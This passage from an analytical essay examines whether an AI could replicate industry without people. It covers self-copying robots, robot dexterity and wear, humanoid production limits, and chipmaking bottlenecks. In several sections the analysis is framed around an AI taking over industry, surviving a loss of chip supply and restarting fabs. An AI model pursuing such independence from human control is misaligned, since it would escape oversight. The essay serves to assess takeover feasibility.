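The first RepRap is usually said to have been able to print about half of its own parts, not counting fasteners. In 2008 it printed every plastic part for its first copy, but the metal parts and electronics, including the motors and chips, had to come from elsewhere, and people had to put everything together. *More Recent Developments*, which describes the field in about 2020, notes that 3D printers in general could not yet make a complete robot, with its electronics, motors and power source, unassisted.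 Alex Ellery, whose lunar designs depend on printing, regards the motors as a key hurdle.

Moses, Yamaguchi and Chirikjian (2009) came closest to making such parts from scratch. They proposed a "cyclic fabrication system", a network of materials, tools and processes that can produce all or most of its own components, and they tested several pieces of it. They made an electric motor largely from raw materials, used a simple system of this kind to make basic tools, and built a robot arm that could handle and assemble the type of modules it was made of. These were separate experiments, and none produced a robot that copied itself.

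| Machine | What it started from | What it made | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose blocks | Finished blocks | More hooked pairs | Shook the tray |
| Columbia trilobite and seal | Finished modules with motors, batteries and computers | One complete copy of each | Steered the parent |
| Truss Links | Finished bars with motors, batteries and computers | Larger robots and near-copies | Steered the links |
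| Cornell cubes | Finished modules with motors and computers | A complete four-cube copy | Refilled the feeding stations |
| MIT assembler (2024) | Separate gripper, wrist and elbow modules | A complete eight-module copy | Handed over each module |
| RepRap | Plastic filament, ready-made metal parts and electronics | All the plastic parts for a copy | Assembled the printer |
| Cyclic fabrication experiments | Mostly raw materials, for the motor | A motor and basic tools | Planned and ran each experiment |

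The copies become less complete as the starting materials become simpler. Robots that start from finished modules can copy themselves in minutes, whereas the work that started from raw materials produced only a motor. *Evolution of Things* (2011) similarly reported that robots could copy an assembly if they had a supply of modules, but that replicating the modules themselves was unsolved "even in principle". "Even in principle" is too strong, because ordinary factories make such modules all the time. The unsolved problem is making them without the rest of the economy and its workers.

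### Factories where robots build robots

Industry has approached the problem by removing workers from existing factories. In September 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC announced that it would open a plant near Lake Yamanaka in which robots would build other robots with almost no human intervention. According to Freitas and Zachary, the company expected the plant to produce about $70 million of robots and other electronic equipment in its first year with 100 supervisory staff. Within five years it hoped to reach $300 million with 200 people, raising output per person from $700,000 to $1.5 million. An ordinary machine factory with the same output would have needed over ten times as many workers. The figures for the plant are the company's projections, not measured results.

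FANUC's plan was part of a wider Japanese effort. A government study between 1973 and 1976 described a factory in which a crew of 10 would replace about 750 workers and make some 2,000 different parts. The study's long-term goals included "self-reproduction". Freitas and Zachary expected robots that build robots to have a bootstrapping effect, because cheaper robots would be worth using for more jobs, which would increase demand and lead to further automation. Unlike the growth of a self-replicating machine, this growth depends on customers who want to buy the robots and suppliers who can keep up.

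*Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* (Koetsier, 2026) describes production lines in Munich where the German company Agile Robots uses robots to assemble more robots, including a humanoid called Agile ONE. People still do the hardest parts, such as the hands and final assembly. The company aimed to ship thousands of units in 2026, and it relies on Chinese suppliers for speed. Gershenson and Čejková (2021) wrote in *Artificial life* that factories where robots construct other robots had never existed outside fiction, which is too strong if assembly counts as construction.

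Even at this factory, robots do only some of the assembly, and assembly is only the last stage of making a robot. Other plants must first wind the motors, cut and harden the gears, and make the bearings, batteries and circuit boards. Those plants need steel, copper, magnets and chips from still others, so a "robot-building robot factory" with almost no workers of its own can still depend on thousands of people elsewhere. As an illustration, if assembly accounted for a tenth of all the human work that goes into a robot, counting every supplier back to the mine, replacing nine-tenths of the assembly workers would remove only 9% of the total.

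As of December 2026, no machine or factory has made a complete copy of itself, including its electronics, from raw materials without people. The laboratory robots are still early in the NASA team's four phases of experiments. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested whether a copy can make another copy, which the first phase required. The MIT robots attempted a small part of the second phase when they built their beam. No self-copying robot has reached the third phase, which starts from plain metal stock.

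This is only weak evidence that the later phases are impossible, because the existing machines came mostly from small university groups, in one case with help from a one-semester student course. It is better evidence of how much work remains. An AI system could not simply scale up production of these robots, because a thousand times as many robots would need a thousand times as many factory-made modules.

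## Robots: dexterity, breakdowns and how many can be made

### The work robots would have to take over

An AI system that took over existing industry would start with working machines, but it would need robots to do what people now do around them. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects a robot workforce to consist mostly of arms on factory floors, self-driving excavators and cranes, and manipulators on mobile bases. Much of the work would be repetitive, and industry has automated repetitive work for decades. A welding arm in a car plant can repeat the same weld thousands of times because engineers make sure the parts always arrive in the same position.

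Repair is harder to automate because nobody can arrange the job in advance. A failed part may be bent, greasy or stuck, and other parts may block the way to it. The repairer also has to work out what went wrong before starting. In the conversation with Cotra, Lee suspects that chip factories have already automated most of their routine tasks. They still need people, including on night shifts, because machines sometimes break and only someone with very specific knowledge can fix them. Lee also mentions workers who climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables or move through crawl spaces to connect them.

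Small error rates also compound over long jobs. Suppose a repair takes 50 steps and a robot gets each one right 98% of the time. The chance of completing all 50 without a mistake is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. To reach 95%, the robot would need to get each step right 99.9% of the time. A robot that notices and corrects its mistakes can do better. But a mistake during a repair can damage the machine further, whereas a factory can throw away a badly assembled part.

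*Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), rated robots on two tasks that resemble repair. One was connecting the cables inside a desktop computer. Robots could plug connectors into ports that were easy to reach, and in one experiment they did so with 100% success, taking 27 seconds each, but none had tried to connect all the cables inside a cramped case. The other task was assembling flat-pack furniture the robot had never seen. In the closest attempt, a robot at Berkeley positioned planks of a single type while a person put in all the screws. Rivière and Denain consider transfer to new objects and places the main bottleneck in robotics, since most demonstrations show a robot doing the task it trained on in the same setting. This weakness matters more for repair than for assembly-line work because repair largely involves new situations.

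### Minds or bodies

Cotra thinks that humanoid robots are not yet very useful mainly because the AI controlling them is not good enough, as was the case with self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could quickly put existing robots to work. Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, goes further, writing that "Hardware is not the bottleneck." His main evidence is that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since used remotely controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. The machines were evidently capable of skilled work when a person controlled them. Binder adds that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers on a cable, and that robots could have tools mounted directly on their arms instead of gripping tools made for hands.

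The remote-control argument is good because it separates the body from the mind. The prosthesis argument is weaker because, although a split hook has no sense of touch, the wearer can feel the tension in the cable and often has a natural hand as well.

Lee doubts that robot bodies are good enough. He points out that human hands have many touch sensors and can move very precisely. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force. During the conversation, Clara Collier summarised a related argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks argues that engineers do not yet have sensors that can record the signals people use when they handle things, so they cannot collect the data a robot would need to learn from. Collier also gave the usual reply, that robots may not need human senses. Self-driving cars make up for the limits of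 cameras with radar and lidar, and a robot hand might combine pressure sensors with infrared.

Lee also objects that robots are not durable enough. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heal when cut. He concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. Durability therefore seems to be the more important part of his case. Binder's examples do not address it, because remote manipulators show that a machine can do skilled work, but not that it can do so for years without a human mechanic.

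### Robot performance in 2026

Several experiments in 2026 kept the robot the same and changed only what controlled it. *Long-WAM* (2026) tested three control models on a Unitree G1 humanoid grasping objects from a conveyor belt. As the belt sped up from 3 to 7.5 centimetres a second, the success rates of the two older models fell from 75% and 15% to zero, while the new model's stayed between 90% and 100%. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026), general-purpose AI models controlled robotic arms directly. The five stronger models completed a task in at least 70% of trials and the four weaker ones in at most 25%. All of them had trouble with sagging arms and misleading camera angles, but the stronger models were better at detecting and compensating for these problems. Even the stronger models were not precise or efficient enough to work reliably within a practical number of actions.

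Human operators still do much better than AI models with the same equipment. In *TriPilot-FF* (2026), a person steered a robot through long chains of tasks in a kitchen and one other setting, repeating each chain five times, and only one run failed. On PhAIL, a benchmark that Arkhangelskiy describes, the best AI model took about seven times as long per operation as a person operating the same robotic arm remotely. These results support Cotra and Binder on whether robots can do a task at all.

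Robots' success rates vary widely by task. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) reports that a robot almost always picked up and placed objects successfully but usually failed to line a bin with a bag, because bags change shape. *RoboColosseum* (2026) reports that one model stacked bowls in 96% of trials on one arm but closed a laptop in only 4% on a second arm. Another model closed the laptop in 68% of trials on that second arm.

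| Task | Success | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Handling goods in warehouses | Over 99%, possibly 99.9% | Rivière and Denain |
| Picking up and placing objects | 97 of 100 trials | *ZERITH V2.5* |
| Sorting parcels for an hour | About 95%, at a quarter of human speed | Rivière and Denain |
| Sorting bricks, placing dumplings, stacking bowls | 80–85% | *Long-WAM* |
| Stacking bowls, five models | 36–96% | *RoboColosseum* |
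| Stacking cubes, five models | 0–84% | *RoboColosseum* |
| Using keys and similar household challenges | About 52% on average | Rivière and Denain |
| Lining a bin with a bag | 8 of 20 trials | *ZERITH V2.5* |

The warehouse figure comes from interviews with roboticists about commercial deployments, and the parcel figure from a company demonstration. Most of the other figures come from short laboratory trials, so the table gives only a rough ranking of difficulty.

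Robots are also still slow. *Roboclock* (2026) tested frontier models on a real robot arm and generally allowed them four times as long as a person would take. No model completed either throughput task. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 completed one of the other tasks in every attempt, but always too late. Rivière and Denain found that robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, though they can work longer hours. A robot that works at a quarter of human speed for 20 hours does as much as a person in five hours.

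Few groups publish how long a robot runs before it needs help. *Introducing PhAIL* describes a test that measures this, in which an arm moves items from one tote to another and the operator does not know which model is running. Smith's *PhAIL*, a brief news summary, reports that the best model at launch achieved 5% of human throughput and needed help every four minutes. If each rescue took a minute, one person could look after about five such robots, which together would move a quarter as many items as the person could alone. *Habilis-β* (2026) proposes a similar test that counts how many times a robot cannot continue without a person during an hour-long run.

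Some robots have run for longer. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cites one that made espresso for 13 hours and a project whose robots operated autonomously for a combined 104 days at four sites. But it notes that the length of a run alone does not show how much maintenance or human support the robot needed.

A game-playing robot's hardware errors became noticeably more frequent after about five and a half hours of continuous operation, according to *System Design for Maintaining Internal State Consistency in Long-Horizon Robotic Tabletop Games* (2026). The paper attributes 11 of the robot's failures to hardware and 9 to perception or reasoning. Heat is one reason this might happen in humanoids. According to *Humanoid Factors* (2026), hard-working motors produce heat that lowers their efficiency and shortens the life of their parts.

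Arms seem to be less of a problem than hands. *RAIPAL* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents a humanoid arm that, according to the paper's thermal analysis, can hold nearly any load within the human range for longer than a person can. Hands are improving quickly but still wear out. A hand with 22 independently driven joints now costs about $6,500, whereas an older research hand costs over $100,000 (Pei, 2026, *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*). Cheap hands can also perform all 33 grasps in a standard list. But some hands fail after about 50 grasps of a 5-kilogram load, and the forearm was the most common point of failure when the company Figure used its humanoids at a BMW plant.

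By Pei's figures, a robot hand lasts roughly one to two months of work. A working robot may make 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, and manufacturers rate hands for 300,000 to 500,000 cycles. One open-source hand ran for 10,000 cycles without failing, which is about a day's work.

On this evidence, control is the main reason robots cannot yet do most physical jobs. Lee's concern about durability would remain even if AI solved the control problem, and it matters especially for robots that have to replace themselves.

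### The breakdown condition

A robot population can grow only if it builds robots faster than they wear out. Suppose each robot's labour yields b new robots a year, counting the work in mines, smelters and parts factories as well as final assembly. If robots last L years on average, a fraction 1/L of them fails each year. A population of N robots therefore gains bN and loses N/L, so it grows at the rate

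g = b − 1/L.

It grows only if bL, the number of robots that one robot helps to make in its lifetime, is greater than 1.

The table uses b = 0.7, an illustrative value at which each new robot takes about 1.4 robot-years of work.

| Average life | Lost each year | Growth rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% of the population | −0.30 | Halves in 2.3 years |
| 1.43 years | 70% | 0 | Stays the same size |
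| 3 years | 33% | 0.37 | Doubles in 1.9 years |
| 5 years | 20% | 0.50 | Doubles in 1.4 years |
| 10 years | 10% | 0.60 | Doubles in 1.2 years |

A robot population with an average life of one year can lose as many robots in a year as it contains without disappearing, because it keeps building replacements. Durability matters most when the population is near the threshold between shrinking and growing. Extending the average life from one year to three turns decline into growth, but extending it from five years to ten shortens the doubling time by only about three months.

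The formula assumes that the same fraction of robots fails every year, whatever their age. If every robot instead lasted exactly five years, the population would double in just over a year, because most robots in a growing population are young. The threshold of bL = 1 would stay the same.

Robots also need spare parts and repairs, which use labour that could have gone into new robots. Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* assumes that a robot lasts three years and that its yearly maintenance costs a third as much as the robot. If that maintenance uses a third of the labour needed to build a robot, growth at b = 0.7 falls to 0.7 − 0.33 − 0.33, or about 0.03, after subtracting robots that wear out and labour spent on maintenance. The population would then take about 21 years to double.

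Fast-wearing hands could be enough to stop the robot population from growing. Suppose each robot does enough work in a year to build 0.7 of a new robot. Its hands last two months, the rest of it lasts five years, and a new pair of hands takes a tenth of the labour of a whole robot. Each year, replacing six pairs of hands takes as much labour as building 0.6 of a robot, and replacing worn-out robots takes another 0.2. The growth rate is then 0.7 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.1 per year, so the population shrinks. Tougher hands, hands that take less labour to make, or simple grippers for most jobs could solve this.

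Wear also affects whether companies would buy the robots. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour. If it wore out after a month, it would save only about $21,600, less than its purchase price. At a quarter of human speed, it would have to last nearly six months to break even.

### How many robots companies make now

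The number of humanoids is growing fast, but nobody knows exactly how many there are. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two estimates of worldwide shipments, 19,100 and over 22,000. It also reports an industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 worldwide, over five times as many as a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). The highest figure, more than 40,000 from China, comes from an industry report cited in Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). The counts probably use different definitions of a humanoid.

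Most of these robots do not do industrial work. According to Yang's *Counterpoint* (2026), a Chinese news report on one firm's estimates, entertainment, research, education and data collection together accounted for over 60% of shipments. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and logistics for 5%, which would put about 4,000 of the 22,000 robots in factories and warehouses.

Tesla has the most ambitious targets. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla made a few dozen Optimus humanoids a week in the second quarter of 2026 and several hundred a week in August. Its source, The Information's *Tesla's Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins*, also describes problems with the hands and the automated equipment on the production line. Tesla uses most of the robots for testing, training and collecting data. Those that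 work in its factories do specific tasks in supervised areas.

In October 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced that early production had begun on a new high-volume line in Fremont, California. Tesla has installed most of the line, which it designed to make a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week. Musk estimated that reaching that target would take "a year, maybe longer" (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). In early December he gave the fourth quarter of 2027 as the likely date for large-scale production (EconoTimes, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*). Tesla managers' nearer goal was 1,000 a week by the end of 2026.

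Musk's list of remaining problems fits Lee's argument as well as Cotra's. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that the list includes the AI, the robot's design and making sure that the robot does not wear out after a month of use. By the breakdown condition, robots that lasted a month would each have to yield new ones at a rate of more than 12 a year to keep their numbers up.

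### How fast production could grow

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), also for Epoch AI, examines how quickly factories could increase production if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. It assumes that ordinary people run the factories and largely sets aside the possibility that robots would help build more robots, which would speed up growth after the first few waves of production.

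Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, along with 81,000 four-legged robots, 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners. Humanoid output was doubling every six months, and at that rate would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. They do not trust this trend, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. The output of four-legged robots, which already do inspection and security work, is a better guide, and it doubles every ten months.

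Denain and Rivière looked at wartime production to estimate how much a surge in demand could speed up manufacturing growth. American fighter output was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year after it, so the annual growth factor was multiplied by 2.2. The equivalent multiplier was 1.7 for American tanks, 1.4 for Soviet tanks, and 1.7 for artillery shells in America and Europe after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They use a range of 1.4 to 2.2, which leaves out the smallest increase (1.2, for small drones during the war in Ukraine) and the largest (4.65, for American synthetic rubber).

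In the study's scenario, demand surges at the end of 2027, when humanoid output has reached 200,000 a year and is doubling every nine months. Output is then growing 2.5-fold a year, and the wartime range would raise that to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold. After three years at the wartime rates, output would be about 9 to 34 million humanoids a year, close to the study's rounded range of 10 to 30 million. The calculation does not check whether there would be enough factories and parts, so the study covers those separately.

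New factories take months or years to build. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China with unlimited money, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, equivalent to 20 of Tesla's Texas plants. It would take about 40,000 people to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

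The floor-space estimate depends on a factory that has not yet met its production target. The American company Agility makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year in a 70,000-square-foot plant and aims for 10,000. Denain and Rivière assume that the plant will reach 60% of that target, at least 12 times its current output. This assumption is untested but reasonable, because the resulting production density is close to that of car factories.

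Parts are the tighter limit. The study divides the world's current output of each component by the number that one humanoid needs.

| Component | Humanoids a year that current output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
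| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

A reducer is a set of gears that converts a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong rotation that a joint needs. The world makes about 3 million precision planetary reducers a year. A humanoid uses six, mostly in joints that carry heavy loads, so current output is enough for about 500,000 humanoids. Fewer could be built in practice because other industries need reducers too. Cameras, bearings, batteries and wiring are far more plentiful.

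Tesla's target of a million robots a year is twice this ceiling for the whole world, unless Optimus needs fewer of these reducers or Tesla adds its own supply. Dexterous hands would make the shortage worse, because Denain and Rivière's figures are for a fairly simple robot, and they estimate that complex hands could triple the number of reducers it needs. They say Optimus has roughly 50 actuators per hand, but Pei, citing patent analyses, counts 25 in each arm, so 50 may be the total for both arms.

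The limit on production should rise, because making reducers does not require clean rooms or the nanometre precision of chip-making. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand, and think a surge could increase it 10- to 30-fold. Their estimates of yearly production at the end of 2030, three years after the hypothetical surge, are as follows:

| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | High end |
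|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million, if things go unusually well |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million, plausible but near the limit of reducer supply |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion, which would be hard because of propeller supply |

The humanoid figures are lower than the wartime comparison suggests because factories would be under construction for much of 2028, leaving only about two years of production at full speed.

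### Converting the world's car factories

Todd's figure is about a hundred times higher. He starts from the world's annual car production, which is 90 million cars at 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. If car factories could produce half that weight in humanoids, at about 80 kilograms each, they would make about 840 million a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks they might reach it in under five years. He notes that scaling up would probably take much longer without the car factories. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion by doubling every year takes 17 years.

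Much of the gap comes from measuring factory capacity by weight. A humanoid is far lighter than a car but has many more joints, and Denain and Rivière expect it to need about as much factory space as a car. By their estimate, converting every car factory in the world would yield about 80 million humanoids a year, less than a tenth of Todd's figure. The rest comes from different assumptions about how much of the car industry switches to humanoids, how long it has to switch and how quickly suppliers can expand. Todd also expects advanced AI to speed up the process, an effect Epoch's study leaves out.

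A reader of Todd's estimate objected that final assembly is rarely the bottleneck, because a large factory depends on several layers of suppliers and robots need much more precise parts than cars do. The reader expected the scale-up to take 20 years. Todd had acknowledged that some other part, such as a sensor, might be the limit. Epoch's figures suggest that the limit would be reducers. A billion humanoids a year would need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times current output. Production would have to grow about 4.6-fold every year to reach that in five years. American synthetic rubber production grew at about that rate during the Second World War, but it started from almost nothing.

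## Computer chips, the hardest part to replicate

Manufacturers could make far more reducers within a few years if demand rose. Output of advanced chips is harder to increase, because a few companies control many of the steps and each relies on the others' products. Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure*, a map of the supply chain from raw materials to AI services, shows 109 stages in 15 countries. At 32 of those stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply.

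### From quartz to a packaged processor

An AI chip starts as quartz, a compound of silicon and oxygen. Furnaces remove the oxygen, and chemical plants purify the silicon until almost no other atoms remain. A crystal puller then melts the silicon in a crucible and slowly draws out a single large crystal, which saws cut into wafers 30 centimetres across. The crucible must also be extremely pure, and the best quartz for making it comes from Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina.

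A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits on each wafer in layers. One machine coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it. Other machines develop the pattern, etch away material, deposit new material and inspect the result. The wafer goes through this cycle dozens of times. A packaging plant then cuts the wafer into chips and mounts each processor next to stacks of memory.

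| Step | Equipment | Main suppliers | Work people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartz | Diggers, mills, acid baths | Sibelco, The Quartz Corp | Run the mines and repair the plant |
| Pure silicon | Furnaces, chemical reactors | Wacker, Hemlock, Tokuyama | Maintain the reactors |
| Wafers | Crystal pullers, saws, polishers | Shin-Etsu, Sumco | Prepare the pullers and check the crystals |
| Lithography | Lithography and coating machines | ASML, with Zeiss mirrors and Trumpf lasers; Tokyo Electron | Install, repair and recalibrate machines |
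| Etching, deposition, inspection | Vacuum chambers, furnaces, microscopes | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, KLA | Service chambers, trace faults, adjust settings |
| Packaging | Saws, bonding machines, testers | TSMC; SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for memory | Set up lines and investigate failed chips |

Globaia lists Zeiss's mirrors and Shin-Etsu's photoresist among the products with no alternative supplier. That seems too strong for photoresist, which other Japanese companies also make, but a fab can't switch photoresists without extensive testing.

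The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips. Its fabs, most of them in Taiwan, could process over 17 million wafers in 2025, counting smaller wafers by area, according to its annual report. TSMC uses nearly 10% of the island's electricity, Focus Taiwan reports. Inside a modern fab, vehicles on overhead tracks carry the wafers from machine to machine, so people rarely handle them. The work left for people is largely maintenance and diagnosis. ASML, for example, has support engineers in Arizona who keep customers' lithography machines running day and night.

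### Lithography machines and the fabs that use them

Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that manufacturers use for the most complex chips. In each machine, a laser vaporises 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, and the hot tin emits light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Mirrors direct this light onto the wafer. At this precision, a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can matter.

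The newest type of lithography machine, High NA EUV, weighs more than 150 tonnes. Intel received one in Oregon in over 250 crates, which filled 43 freight containers and travelled on several cargo planes and then 20 trucks. Each machine costs about €350 million, compared with €170–200 million for an ordinary EUV machine, according to heise's *Lithography systems*.

ASML is far from closure even for its own product. It has 5,100 suppliers, and about 80% of its bill of materials comes from them, according to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025. An AI that took over ASML's assembly halls would therefore gain only the last stage of production. The suppliers have suppliers too, and some of the materials are politically sensitive. When China restricted exports of rare earths in 2025, ASML had already spent over a year preparing, mainly because its machines contain rare-earth magnets.

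ASML sold only 48 EUV machines in 2025, along with 279 of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) type (ASML, *Financial performance*). It put its capacity for ordinary EUV machines at around 65 in 2026 and planned to add 30% for 2027, which would bring it to about 85, and was considering another 30% for 2028 (ASML, 2026). By July, nearly all of the capacity through 2027 had buyers, according to Euronext. By October, ASML expected demand to exceed its planned capacity in 2027 and 2028, and some customers were asking about machines for 2029 and 2030 (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*).

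At 30% annual growth, output doubles every 2.6 years, whereas humanoid production has recently doubled every six months. Better machines make up part of the difference. ASML's current standard model exposes 230 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for the previous model, and the company also upgrades machines that customers already own.

A leading chip fab costs $20–40 billion and takes three to five years to build, according to the blogger dnhkng in *The Silicon Leash*. Those figures are second-hand, but TSMC's plans are roughly consistent with them. In January 2026, TSMC expected its investments at the time to increase output mainly in 2028 and 2029, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's earnings call. TSMC had spent $101 billion on plant and equipment over the previous three years.

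### Why a few grams need so many tonnes

Freitas and Merkle compare the mass of a machine with the mass of what it makes. Their example is a chip-making machine that weighs several tonnes and makes chips that weigh several ounces each, a ratio of about 35,000. At one chip a minute, it would produce its own mass in chips in about 24 days. It still would not have copied itself, because it consists mostly of metal, glass and motors, which it cannot make.

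For a modern AI chip, the ratio is much higher. The silicon in a large processor weighs about 1.5 grams, so a 150-tonne High NA lithography machine weighs around 100 million times as much, and the fab needs hundreds of other machines as well. Each machine helps to make many chips, but even a year's output is light compared with the equipment. A finished wafer weighs roughly 130 grams, so TSMC's entire 2025 capacity of 17 million wafers weighs about 2,200 tonnes, about the same as fifteen High NA machines.

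Importing chips is therefore the obvious choice for a small replicator. To make its own, a lunar factory that needed a few kilograms of chips a year would have to carry, and later copy, thousands of tonnes of equipment. This is why chips top most lists of vitamin parts.

Suppose that a humanoid robot weighs 80 kilograms, including 50 grams of chips, and that an automated industry makes everything except the chips. The industry has 99.94% closure by mass. To build a million robots, it must still import 50 tonnes of chips, which would fit on one large cargo plane. Without those chips, none of the robots could move.

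On Earth, the mass ratio matters less, because a large industry can use the same equipment to make billions of chips. An AI that controlled existing fabs would still need thousands of different inputs to keep the equipment running. Some of those inputs are chips, because lithography machines and robots contain computers. A long interruption in chip production would therefore eventually make it impossible to repair the machines that make chips.

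### Settling for simpler chips

An AI without EUV machines could use DUV machines instead. DUV machines can print features down to just over 30 nanometres, and the first EUV machines down to 13 nanometres (Middleton, 2024, *5 things you should know about High NA EUV lithography*). Since (30/13)² is about 5.3, a DUV machine that exposes each layer once can fit only about a fifth as many features into the same area. Manufacturers can print finer patterns by exposing a layer several times, but this takes more machine time and materials.

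They have made advanced chips with this technique. TSMC used DUV to make Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of 2020. The table compares it with the B200, which Nvidia announced in 2024 and TSMC makes with EUV. The energy figures are each chip's maximum power divided by its peak speed for 16-bit calculations, both from Nvidia's specifications.

| | Older generation (DUV) | Newer generation (EUV) |
|---|---|---|
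| Wavelength of light | 193 nanometres for the finest patterns | 13.5 nanometres |
| Machines ASML sold in 2025 | 279 | 48 |
| Makers of the machines | ASML, Nikon, Canon and others | ASML |
| Example chip | A100 | B200 |
| Energy per trillion calculations | 1.3 joules | 0.44 joules |

With the same amount of electricity, A100s would do about a third as many calculations as B200s. Nvidia's 2017 V100, made with an earlier DUV process, uses 2.4 joules per trillion calculations and would do less than a fifth as many as the B200. Going back to DUV would reduce the computing power that a given power supply can support by roughly 65–80%.

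This probably overstates the loss, because some of the improvement came from better designs, which an AI could keep. Nvidia's V100 did about six times as many calculations as the P100, using the same power and nearly the same manufacturing process. But the estimate also assumes that the AI could run a DUV process at its limits, which requires repeated exposures. The loss would be much larger with a cruder process.

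Most of a robot's electronics don't need advanced chips. ASML notes that manufacturers can make the simplest chips, such as sensors, with mature lithography. An AI that lost two-thirds of its computing power could still run a third as many copies of itself, or run the same number more slowly, so having to use older chips looks like a serious but not fatal setback.

Falling back to DUV eliminates fewer suppliers than one might hope. It removes the dependence on ASML's EUV machines, including their tin-droplet light source and Zeiss mirrors, but a DUV fab still needs pure silicon, photoresist, vacuum chambers and very clean water, and its lasers need neon. According to dnhkng, Ukraine supplied about half of the world's chip-grade neon before 2022. Globaia also maps a parallel Chinese supply chain, which includes the chipmaker SMIC and the equipment makers Naura and AMEC. China has built it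 without access to EUV machines, so the fallback is realistic for a large industrial country with an experienced workforce, but this is far from showing that machines could do it alone.

### How long chips last

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimates that a graphics processor, the usual type of AI chip, lasts about five to seven years. An AI that lost its supply of new chips would have roughly that long to start making its own, plus any time it gained from stockpiles and salvage.

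The figure is a rough guide, not a measured failure rate. Owners often replace chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, so an AI that couldn't buy newer ones might keep using its old chips for longer. Running them cooler and more slowly would also make them last longer.

How quickly the number of working chips would fall depends on when chips fail. Suppose the number of chips has been doubling every year and each chip lasts exactly six years. Most chips would then be fairly new when supply stops. Almost nine-tenths would still work after three years, but only half after five and none after six. If a sixth of the surviving chips failed each year instead, about 58% would be left after three years and a third after six. In the first case, an AI would have plenty of computing power while it tried to restart production, but would then lose it very quickly.

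Given this deadline, the AI's survival depends heavily on how quickly it can restart the industry. It would probably survive if that took four years, but if it took 20, nearly all its chips would fail first.

### Knowledge that isn't in the textbooks

Lee's estimate is among the longest. In his conversation with Cotra, he imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might well need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan have tacit knowledge, which they use in their work but haven't written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. AI Impacts likewise describes much chipmaking knowledge as "local and illegible", because engineers pass it on through apprenticeship and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

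Dnhkng cites the gap between TSMC and Samsung as evidence. Both companies use ASML's machines, but on the 3-nanometre generation in 2025 over 90% of TSMC's chips reportedly worked, compared with about 50% of Samsung's. Samsung had also adopted a new transistor design for that generation, which may explain part of the difference. The gap is also weak evidence for a delay of decades. An AI that did only as well as Samsung would have to process 1.8 times as many wafers as TSMC to get the same number of working chips, which would be expensive but manageable. However, Samsung has thousands of experienced engineers, so its results don't show how well someone without any would do.

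TSMC's training programme may be more informative. According to dnhkng, the company gave American engineers 12 to 18 months of practical training in Taiwan before they worked at its Arizona fab. Experts who cooperate can evidently pass on a good deal of this knowledge in a year or two, whereas Lee's figure of decades depends on the experts being gone.

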